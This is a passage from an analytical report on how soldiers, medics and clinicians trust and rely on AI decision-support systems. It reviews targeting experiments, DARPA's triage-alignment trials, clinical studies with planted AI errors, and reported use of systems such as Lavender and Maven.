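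Military work includes both situations. An analyst who sees a box round a vehicle in clear video is in much the same position as the Australian trainees, and can at least look at the vehicle. A targeting officer who receives a ranked list from data-fusion software may have little to compare it with, like the Patriot crews in 2003. The robot experiments are probably a better guide to how people in this position would act, even though the participants were civilians. A medic deciding which casualty to treat first may be in a similar position, since nobody can know at that moment what the right order is.

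The advice in these studies was wrong half the time, so participants had no chance to lose the habit of checking it. The studies therefore cannot show how people respond to a system that is usually right. None of them told participants how often, or in which conditions, the advice would be wrong, although Israeli researchers have run experiments that vary what operators are told. For the vehicle detector in the earlier examples, a good test would make the advice right 90% of the time in the desert and 55% of the time in a city. It would give these figures to half of the operators and record how many boxes each group accepted after the drone crossed into the city.

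## Experiments that change what operators are told

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested whether more information about a machine's advice changes how military personnel respond to it. The researchers built a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that "explainable AI" features reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

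*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. More detailed information eliminated the gap. A commenter on the Schneier post explains that both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and that the scenarios in the second experiment included three items of source data.

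Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars keep assuming people will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, although hardly anyone has tested this. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he says theirs is a single study with clear limitations.

### What approval rates can show

Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that analysts recommend and 70% of those that software recommends, whether or not the recommendations are sound. Comparing the two rates would show algorithm aversion, yet the officers approve 70% of the software's bad recommendations, which most people would call automation bias. The comparison can show only whether officers defer to software more than to analysts. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler write in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* that this was the question they set out to answer.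 It differs from the question in the robot experiments, where people gave up most of the answers that a machine contradicted.

Preferring the analyst is also a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable, and an officer who has no error rate for either can't know whether it is. The stronger preference for analysts when collateral damage is high could be reasonable too. Suppose officers think that analysts are right 93% of the time and the software 88%. If a wrong strike is four times as bad as a missed target, officers should act on recommendations that are at least 80% likely to be right, so they approve both. If more civilians are at risk and a wrong strike is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 91% and they approve only the analyst's recommendation, even though their opinion of the software hasn't changed.

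The second experiment does not show whether source data improved the officers' judgement. To show that, the scenarios would need right answers, or at least some recommendations that the evidence supported and others that it didn't. The following made-up figures, in which half of the recommendations are sound, show why.

| | Sound recommendations approved | Unsound ones approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
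| No source data | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Source data that reassures | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Source data that informs | 75% | 25% | 50% |

In the second row, officers approve more recommendations, both sound and unsound, but are no better at telling them apart. In the third row, they are much better at telling them apart, but their overall approval rate is unchanged. Counting only approvals would therefore show an effect in the second row and miss the improvement in the third.

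Officers can also close a gap in approval between the two sources by approving either more of the software's strikes or fewer of the analysts'. If the source data appeared only in the second experiment, as the reader's description suggests, another difference between the experiments could have contributed to the change.

The same reader reports that participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. A high approval rate can therefore reflect a willingness to use force as much as confidence in the software. These differences between participants wouldn't distort the comparison between sources if each participant's source was chosen at random.

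The replica would be a good way to run the missing test. The researchers could write two versions of each scenario, identical except for one item of source data. In one, a suspect's phone was in the building an hour ago, and in the other it was last there two days ago. If source data improves judgement, approvals should fall in the second version. Competent officers should agree that a two-day-old location is weaker evidence, even though they may disagree about how many civilian deaths a target justifies.

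Another commenter on the Schneier post raises a problem this test wouldn't catch. A user who sees only some of the evidence can't tell what the system has left out. Suppose software has 200 pieces of information about each person, and each piece has a 2% chance of looking suspicious when the person is innocent. About three in four innocent people would then have at least three suspicious items. If the display shows only the three most incriminating items, most innocent people will look guilty. An operator therefore needs to know how the software chose those items, and should also be able to see evidence against the recommendation.

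### Disclosing a weakness before use

With an operator's card, people learn a system's limits before they start work. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested something similar with 418 British adults and a skin cancer detection model. Each participant rated 15 predictions. The display showed a picture of a mole or other mark, a score for how likely it was to be melanoma, a reliability score for how familiar the case was to the model, and a heat map.

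In the introduction, one group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and was also told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the model's prediction. After each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy.

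The group that learned of the weakness gave significantly different ratings from the group that saw no examples, though not on every measure. Overall trust in the system, measured by a separate questionnaire, did not differ between the two groups once the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI and other background differences. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference.

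This result is weaker support for disclosure than it seems. The fifth group received both the examples and the warning, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same kind of examples without the warning. Those two groups did not differ significantly.

The warning was also not very useful for this task because it described what happens when someone alters a picture, and participants couldn't tell which of their 15 predictions a slight change would have reversed. A warning such as "Do not use in towns" is better because an operator knows when the drone is over a town. The reliability score gave information about the case on the screen, but every group saw it, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

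Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The model's accuracy varied across five sets of cases. The set explained about 6% of the variation in people's trust ratings, but about 31% of the variation in how far those ratings were from the model's actual performance. The researchers take the 31% as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but it could equally arise if they hadn't. If everyone rated every set at 70 out of 100, the ratings would be 20 points too high for a set with 50% accuracy and exactly right for one with 70%, so the set would explain all of the variation in the errors. The 6% is better evidence of whether people noticed, and it is a small effect.

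Participants' trust also did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. Because the study compared average ratings with average performance, it couldn't show whether anyone trusted the right predictions more than the wrong ones. Participants were also not asked to accept or reject a diagnosis.

### Practising on cases with known answers

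Earlier studies that Ventura and colleagues review found that the accuracy people observe often influences them more than the accuracy they are told. Operators rarely observe accuracy on a battlefield, but a training course can show them cases with known answers. For the vehicle detector that is right 90% of the time in the desert and 55% of the time in a city, 20 clips of each would be enough to show the difference. An operator would see about two errors in the desert clips and nine in the city clips, and the chance of not seeing more errors in the city is below 1%. Twenty clips are far too few to measure the detector's accuracy, but operators only need to see where it is worse, and they could then get the exact figures from the card.

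### Dashboard or chatbot

Nguyen and colleagues did measure decisions in their experiment, which compared a dashboard, a chatbot and no explanations for alerts about cyberattacks on drones. All the participants had some experience with AI or machine learning. The system's verdicts were right 70% of the time. The dashboard showed which features of the data had influenced a verdict and what would have changed it, and people with the chatbot could get the same information by asking.

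By the measures in the earlier section, explanations made people much less likely to keep a right answer when the system was wrong. The researchers' other figures are more encouraging. Let a be the share of right verdicts that people accepted and b the share of wrong ones. If each decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, then

agreement = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b).

The paper gives agreement and accuracy for each group, so both shares can be calculated.

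| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Right verdicts accepted (calculated) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (calculated) | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Difference | 6 points | 23 points | 13 points |

On these figures, the dashboard helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Its users accepted many more of the right verdicts and no more of the wrong ones. The chatbot helped less, because its users also accepted more wrong verdicts.

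This is hard to reconcile with the measure of self-reliance. By that measure, chatbot users kept only 11% of their right first answers when the system was wrong, so they should have accepted nearly 90% of the wrong verdicts, not 80%. One possible reason is that some participants never had a right first answer when the system was wrong. The measure is undefined for them, and counting them as zero would make the average too low. The individual answers would show whether this happened. Whatever the explanation, with about 19 people in each group and six wrong verdicts, the dashboard's advantage over the chatbot might be due to chance.

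Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). They also thought they understood the system slightly better with the chatbot, but their decisions were no more accurate. A unit that chose between the two by asking its operators might therefore pick the wrong one.

The researchers included wrong answers given with high confidence and right answers given with low confidence, so that people couldn't rely on the system's confidence and would have to examine the explanations. This was sensible for their purpose, but the experiment therefore can't show whether explanations add anything to a well-calibrated confidence figure. The participants were also auditing alerts after the event, and someone responding to an attack in progress may not have time to open a dashboard or question a chatbot.

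### Choosing between two models

Newen and colleagues tested their uncertainty maps on 196 German-speaking adults, who each played a company owner choosing software to recognise handwritten numbers. One group saw only accuracy figures. The other also saw both the maps and individual images marked as certain or uncertain, so the study didn't compare an overview with explanations of individual cases.

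People could make a sensible choice from the figures alone. They trusted a model that scored 95% in one test and 90% in a second more than one that fell from 99% to 80%, a drop that suggested it had partly memorised its examples. When people who saw the maps then compared two models with identical accuracy, they preferred the one that had fewer uncertain images and whose uncertain images did look hard to read.

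Of the 85 people who said how they had decided, 36 went by the number of uncertain points and 29 by whether the labels on single images made sense. Both clues favoured the same model, so people could choose it without understanding the map. Counting uncertain points is risky because an overconfident model also has few of them. A better test would include a model that was rarely uncertain but often wrong.

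The maps did not make people more satisfied with the explanation or more trusting of it than the figures did. The paper describes a rise in mistrust as statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.070, above the researchers' own limit of 0.05. Some participants found the coloured background confusing. Participants had to choose between two models, which is a buyer's task, and never had to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

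### Asking for an answer first

Designers can change when people see the information rather than the information itself. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people had to commit to their own judgement before they saw the AI's advice. This reduced over-reliance and sometimes improved joint performance. Researchers call such a step a cognitive forcing function. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding one to systems like theirs, though they note that earlier studies of such measures were mostly in low-risk settings.

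A unit that recorded its operators' first answers in exercises could also calculate the measures of appropriate reliance for them.

Having operators judge every object before they see the detector's flags takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, a detector flagged 68 of 1,000 objects. At ten seconds each, an operator can check the flags in about 11 minutes. Judging all 1,000 objects first would take nearly three hours, and the detector would save no time. A unit could instead hide the flags on a random sample of 50 objects, which would take about eight minutes to judge. That should be enough to keep operators in practice and to show whether they are paying attention. However, the sample would contain only one launcher on average, which is too few to give a good estimate of how many launchers operators miss.

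Reviews can't yet reliably rank such measures. A large survey that Ventura and colleagues cite found that researchers use very different interventions and measure trust in different ways, so their results are often hard to compare.

### What senior officers say they trust

Experiments with senior officers have mostly asked about trust without giving them any advice to follow. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features across descriptions so that the researcher can estimate the effect of each one. Officers read nine descriptions of a new military technology and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

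The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a difference of less than half a step on the original scale. Trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust, but trust did not depend on which other country had adopted the technology.

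None of the features was an explanation of the system's output. Precision is the feature most like a test result, and officers evidently cared about it. One wrote that a strike system with no human to hold accountable should be more than 95% accurate.

The descriptions also included outcomes, such as many civilian deaths, that an operator cannot know when deciding whether to use a system. The article presents the findings as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers read about an army using a new technology in a large war. In an account for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko himself describes the research as being about willingness to work with these systems on the battlefield.

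Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to work reliably, but his survey measured an attitude. The two can differ, and he warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. An officer might rate a system two out of five for trust in a classroom and still accept its target at night, with no other information and someone waiting for an answer. The survey therefore can't support his claim to have contradicted research in which service members deferred uncritically to machines.

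### Better judgement or more acceptance

Of these studies, only the drone experiment measured both what people decided and whether the advice was right. Its dashboard probably helped people tell good advice from bad, and its chatbot may also have helped, though less.

| What changed | Participants | What the study found | Better at telling right advice from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data for a strike | Israeli military personnel | Machine and analyst recommendations gained similar approval | Unknown |
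| Warning about small image changes | British adults | Some ratings differed | Unknown |
| Dashboard of explanations | People with AI experience | Accuracy rose by 12 points | Probably |
| The same explanations from a chatbot | People with AI experience | Accuracy rose by 9 points | Perhaps |
| Map of uncertain images | German-speaking adults | No more satisfaction or trust than with figures | Unknown for individual answers |
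| Precision of a system | Senior US officers | Stated trust rose | Unknown |

None of the studies with military participants tested a dashboard, a chatbot, a disclosed weakness or a requirement to answer first. Describing an adviser as extensively tested made the West Point cadets change more answers, but it couldn't help them choose which advice to follow. The evidence so far is that information can make soldiers more willing to accept advice. To reduce wrong strikes, an armed force would need to test its displays with some recommendations that operators should reject.

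## Trials of AI in battlefield triage

Triage means sorting casualties when there are more than medics can treat at once. A common scheme has four groups: immediate, delayed, minimal and expectant. Expectant casualties will probably die even if treated with the supplies at hand. Much of the sorting depends on facts, such as whether a lung has collapsed, even if nobody can tell in the dark. But medics who agree about every wound can still disagree about whether to treat one critically injured soldier or three others who are less badly hurt but will die without help.

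*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) gives a civilian example of triage. After a gunman fired on a concert in Las Vegas in October 2017, more than 200 people with gunshot wounds reached one hospital, where a small team with few resources had to sort them over several hours.

Testers can count a vehicle detector's errors because people agree on what a tank is. When DARPA (2022) announced its In the Moment research programme, it pointed out that this method fails where experts disagree about the right outcome. The programme instead tests whether an algorithm can make the choices a particular trusted person would make, and whether people will then delegate decisions to it.

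### How In the Moment works

According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax build the algorithms, and CACI runs the evaluation. Matt Turek, the programme's manager at the time, expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and ones that a person can override.

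The contractors start by measuring a medic's attributes, meaning lasting tendencies that influence hard choices. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Soar Technology measured two attributes. People who score high on "volume of life" try to save as many casualties as possible, while those who score low concentrate on the worst injured. "Quality of life" is a preference for patients who are likely to recover well. Participants read a story about a combat medic, and at certain points they see two casualties and pick one of five courses of action. The researchers estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 choices per scenario, but they used far fewer, about 12 per attribute in one study, and smoothed the answers into a curve.

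Developers then tune an algorithm to the medic's profile. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a formula picks the option closest to the profile.

Suppose a lorry has hit a soldier on foot and overturned. The driver, who caused the crash by speeding, belongs to the medic's unit. The pedestrian comes from another unit and did nothing wrong. They seem equally badly hurt. A later evaluation used two attributes that apply here. Merit focus is how much weight someone gives to patients' responsibility for what happened, and affiliation focus is how far they favour their own unit. Treating the pedestrian first rates 1 for merit and 0 for affiliation, and treating the driver first rates 0 and 1. The results below use made-up profiles for two medics and straight-line distance as the formula.

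| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance to "driver first" | Distance to "pedestrian first" | Algorithm treats first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.36 | Pedestrian |
| Medic B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.14 | Driver |

Medic A's distance to "pedestrian first", for example, is √[(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)²] = 0.36. Anyone with the ratings and the profile can check this step, but the ratings are harder to check because they come from a language model.

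An alignment score then compares the algorithm's choices with the medic's. Cohn and colleagues base theirs on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ:

D = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

where p is the share of the medic's choices that are of a given kind, q is the algorithm's share, and m is the average of the two. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a medic picks the option that saves most lives in 80% of cases. If the score is 1 − D, an algorithm that does so in 70% of cases scores 0.99, and one that does so in 20% scores 0.72. The real version compares smoothed curves instead of two percentages.

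This score compares overall patterns, so an algorithm can get a perfect score and still disagree with a medic about particular casualties. For example, out of ten cases, the medic might depart from the rule of saving the most lives in cases 1 and 2, and the algorithm in cases 3 and 4. Both follow the rule 80% of the time, which gives a score of 1, but they disagree in four of the ten cases.

Finally, participants read a series of decisions by an anonymous decision-maker, rate how much they trust it, and say whether they would delegate similar decisions to it. In Soar Technology's studies, nobody told them whether the decision-maker was a person or an algorithm, and they saw no alignment scores or explanations.

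### Results from the American evaluations

Cohn and colleagues first tried this with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. For the next study, they shortened the scenarios and added scores for the severity of each casualty's injuries, among other changes. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life stayed weak. The researchers then devised a new way of scoring the attributes and applied it to the same study, and this time they found the link for both attributes. This is weaker evidence than a result predicted in advance, because researchers who try enough scoring methods may find one that works by chance. The new method still needs to be tested on new participants.

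In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues present the evaluation team's results for 64 military medical staff. They had recruited 75, including 52 combat medics. They don't name the phase of the programme in their slides, but the tests covered several attributes at once, which matches Kitware's description of the second phase, begun in April 2025.

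The team measured each person's attributes and then showed them decisions by an algorithm tuned to a similar profile, one tuned to a very different profile, and an untuned one. People trusted an algorithm more when its choices were closer to their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. Both results are statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

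When participants had to choose between the tuned and untuned algorithms, they picked the tuned one 85% of the time. In the team's model, each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.75, though the slides don't define the unit. The 85% is compatible with the 5%, though it looks much more impressive. Some people rate everything generously and others harshly, which weakens a correlation across people but doesn't affect one person's comparison of two algorithms. Kitware's target for the second phase is also 85%. However, the figure only shows which algorithm people preferred, because even a medic who wouldn't have handed a casualty to either had to pick one.

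The slides also report that the attribute scores predicted what people did in virtual reality, including whom they treated first, but they give no effect sizes for this.

Kitware, a contractor on the programme, writes that the first phase showed that alignment increases trust and willingness to delegate. Soar Technology's results do not justify such a definite claim.

Smith and colleagues' pilot for the same programme did include explanations. They recruited 263 people online with no medical training, who made triage choices and then rated their trust in a decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. One group saw the decision-maker's reasons, another could open them with a button, and a third got none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker agreed with the participant. They were 0.64 times as high when there was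 no explanation, but this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The paper concludes that explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the decision-maker, but its estimates suggest a larger effect on those who disagreed. Compared with the group that had the button, people without explanations had 36% lower odds of higher trust if the decision-maker had disagreed with them, and about 10% lower odds if it had agreed. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the pilot gives developers little reason to choose one kind of display over another.

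### The British trials

Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, used the same methods in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, researchers used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to measure participants' merit focus, their affiliation focus, and the weight they gave to saving more lives or to patients' later quality of life. An algorithm then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or didn't. Participants reviewed the medic's decisions and said whether they would delegate to it, and learned only after the exercise that it was AI.

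Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that analysis was still going on, and Dstl seems to have published no findings as of mid-October 2026.

Hiding the AI from participants made sense if the researchers wanted to isolate the effect of shared priorities, since some people like or dislike machines regardless of what the machines decide. But a unit that bought such software would know it was using AI. British medics might be reluctant to delegate to a machine, much as the Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a machine's strikes, so even a strong result from these trials wouldn't show how many medics would knowingly delegate to an AI.

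### Shared values and misjudged wounds

*DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, and presents the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as AI that people are willing to trust and would not be foolish to trust. The trials measure only whether people are willing to trust the algorithm, not whether they would be foolish to do so, which depends largely on how well it judges injuries.

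Suppose that in the lorry example the pedestrian has a bruised leg and the driver is bleeding internally, but the software assesses them as equally hurt. Medic A gives a lot of weight to merit but would not let a man bleed to death for speeding. The algorithm tuned to Medic A would still treat the pedestrian first, because none of the numbers in the table depends on the wounds. Volume of life does depend on them, since saving the most people requires knowing who is likely to survive. But Soar Technology did part of that medical work for participants by giving them severity scores, so its study was a poor test of whether they would notice a misjudged wound.

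The programme responds that alignment is meant to add to competence. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", and Turek notes that other AI researchers already treat error rates as a reason for trust. DARPA also runs a separate triage competition in which drones and ground robots find casualties and assess their injuries in poor visibility. Researchers can reasonably study alignment and competence separately, but a medic would get both in one product. A medic who sees that the algorithm's priorities match their own may assume that it can also recognise a collapsed lung.

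The evaluators could test for this with four algorithms, two that match the medic's priorities and two that don't. In each pair, one algorithm would misread a quarter of the wounds. Because wound readings can be checked for correctness, the evaluators could also calculate the measures of appropriate reliance described earlier. If medics delegated to the two matching algorithms equally readily, even though one misread wounds, alignment would be causing overtrust.

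An algorithm that imitates a medic is also a poor second opinion for that medic. If it agrees that the pedestrian should come first, its agreement is no evidence that the choice is good, because its developers tuned it to agree.

Some preferences should not be copied. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can decide the order in which the wounded are treated, so a medic who put a lightly injured comrade ahead of a dying enemy would be breaking the law. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a preference between people with comparable injuries, which would limit the harm, but alignment can also lead a model to put a less badly injured person first. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents a tool for steering language models with written instructions, includes a scenario with an injured thief and a less badly injured person who tried to stop him. The untuned model treats the thief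 first, as the Convention's standard would require, while the model set to favour people who morally deserve help treats the other person first.

Dstl also hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners. Those practitioners would be using an algorithm that imitates someone else, so they would need to know its priorities. An operator's card could state these in a line or two, such as "Prioritises saving the most lives over treating the worst injured. Ignores which unit casualties belong to and who was to blame." The card would also need to give error rates for each type of wound.

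### When clinicians receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested what clinicians do when software is wrong, though mostly in diagnosis and treatment rather than triage. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

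Doctors who got the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. This average includes the three cases without planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. Every doctor had access to the AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It suggests that a general course on AI, like the one the American memorandum of June 2026 calls for, is not enough protection against errors in a particular system.

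Doctors did much better in a simulated intensive care ward. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 doctors to prescribe two drugs for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose their own doses before they saw advice that supposedly came from an AI. They said they would have stopped a machine from giving the recommended dose for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts doctors who asked a senior colleague for help.

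Errors were easier to catch because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had already committed to an answer, and nobody hurried them. The explanations don't seem to be why the doctors caught them. Eye-tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no more at the accompanying explanations. They didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often either, so they probably recognised a bad dose from what they already knew.

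Less experienced people may be more vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained almost as much from right answers, 13.0 points, but lost 9.6 from wrong ones. If these figures held for other mixes of cases, students would still benefit on average from an AI that was right more than about 43% of the time. But that average counts all errors equally, and sending a bleeding soldier to the back of the queue does more harm than taking an unnecessary second look at a healthy one.

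Clinicians' experience doesn't reliably predict how much they gain from AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had AI assistance, so they too had been missing many of them. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies in which experienced clinicians often seemed to gain less from AI, though not consistently. The review also found that explanations can make clinicians trust incorrect recommendations.

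These percentages won't carry over to combat medics, but some of the conditions behind them might. A medic can see an arm bleeding and reject advice to ignore it, much as the intensive care doctors rejected an absurd dose. With internal bleeding, the medic has less evidence for judging the advice. When choosing between one critical casualty and three others, the medic has nothing to check the advice against, as in the robot experiments.

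Medics may also lack the senior help that doctors in the sepsis study could request. Junior doctors in that study stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations themselves, or 94% counting the cases where they asked for senior help. A medic who has lost radio contact can't ask for help. Medics also don't usually have the roughly seven minutes per patient that the intensive care doctors had.

A test for medics would also need to record more than whether they accepted the advice. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) criticises evaluations of clinical software for treating reliance as a yes-or-no choice. A medic might apply the recommended tourniquet but ignore the software's order of evacuation. The test should score these decisions separately, because whether to apply a tourniquet has a right answer, while the order of evacuation may not.

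## Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used decision-support systems to help choose targets in Gaza since 2023, and the United States used them in Iran in 2026, both on a far larger scale than any experiment. Researchers in an experiment know which of the system's recommendations were wrong, but in these wars the records that might show this are secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous soldiers and officials, or from armies and companies defending their own conduct.

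### Lavender, Gospel and the Israeli reply

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists publish. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each marked person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024), published in an Indian defence journal, reviews these claims, including one that the army used Lavender although it was wrong in about 10% of cases. Another system, Gospel, marked buildings, and a third, Where's Daddy, alerted operators when a marked person entered the family home.

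The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. In a longer statement that June, it described Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The military's procedures require a trained analyst to identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli academics whom Sharma cites, say such tools are used at a very early stage of targeting. An intelligence officer's assessment then goes to a target room, where lawyers, engineers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers accept or reject the target.

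Mimran and Dahan describe how the process is supposed to work, while Abraham's sources describe what they did during part of the war. Both accounts could be true if the army followed the whole process when targeting senior commanders and rushed it for junior militants, which is roughly what the sources claimed. But the accounts conflict on prediction. A score for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction, so either the sources were wrong about the score or the denial depends on a narrow meaning of "prediction". Sharma warns that the report is hard to confirm, but then treats much of it as established.

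### What Lavender's error rate and score could mean

According to Abraham's sources, the officers had an error rate for Lavender, based on a manual check of several hundred people it had marked. Participants in most of the experiments had no error rate for the systems they used.

The 10 percent figure must mean that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked, or 3,700 of the 37,000, were not militants. It can't be the share of all civilians who were wrongly marked, because Gaza has more than 500,000 adult men, and a tenth of the civilians among them would be more than 37,000.

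It is less clear what the checkers counted as an error. According to Sharma, the developers reportedly used "Hamas" so loosely in the training data that it included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted marked civil defence workers as correct identifications, and the true share of civilians among the people marked would be above 10%.

An average error rate also doesn't show which people are most likely to have been misidentified. Suppose 740 of 1,000 marked people have high scores and 3% of them are not militants, while the other 260 score just above the cut-off and 30% of them are not militants. The average error rate is 10%. An officer who knew only that figure would give everyone the same 20 seconds, although people in the second group are ten times as likely to be mistakes. Abraham's sources also said the cut-off moved. Lowering it adds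 people with lower scores, who are more likely to be misidentified, so an error rate measured before the change would understate the rate afterwards.

Officers could have used the score to decide which people to check more carefully, if someone had calibrated it. No published account seems to say whether anyone did. A score of 80 might mean that 80% of people with that score were militants, or only that they ranked above those with 79. Sharma writes that military personnel who rely on such systems don't know how the machine reaches its decisions, so they may not have known which was meant.

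Checking that a target is a man removes only the women who were wrongly marked. If 30 of the 100 wrongly marked people in this example were women, the check would leave 70 civilians among 970 targets, or 7%. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 100 analysts spent an hour on each name instead, they would need about 46 working days, which is slow for an army at war but possible.

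Automation bias may not explain the 20-second checks. Abraham's sources said that the army didn't require them to examine why the machine had marked someone. Officers may have checked quickly because the rules allowed it, and may have trusted the machine no more than the Israeli personnel in the experiments did. Those personnel were less willing to approve strikes proposed by a machine than by an analyst.

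Better knowledge of Lavender's errors would also have prevented few of the deaths that the army reportedly accepted in advance. According to the reports Sharma reviews, the army at one point allowed 15 to 20 civilians to be killed for each junior militant. With a 10% error rate, ten such strikes could kill one person whom Lavender had wrongly marked and up to 200 others whom nobody had mistaken for militants.

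### How a target moves through Maven

In Iran, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs and covers the steps between gathering intelligence and reviewing a target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. As Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, the software identifies possible targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said people used to move detections by hand across eight or nine systems.

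A target then passes through what the military calls the kill chain. The fullest public account of this process in Iran is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The chain has traditionally included intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, commanders and launch crews. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

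A target can enter Maven in at least two ways. A model may detect an object in new imagery, or staff may load a site that has been in an intelligence database for years. For a detection, an operator mainly needs to know how often the model mislabels such objects, and Maven's 60% accuracy in the Army's 2024 evaluations is relevant evidence. If the site came from a database, the operator mainly needs to know when somebody last looked at it.

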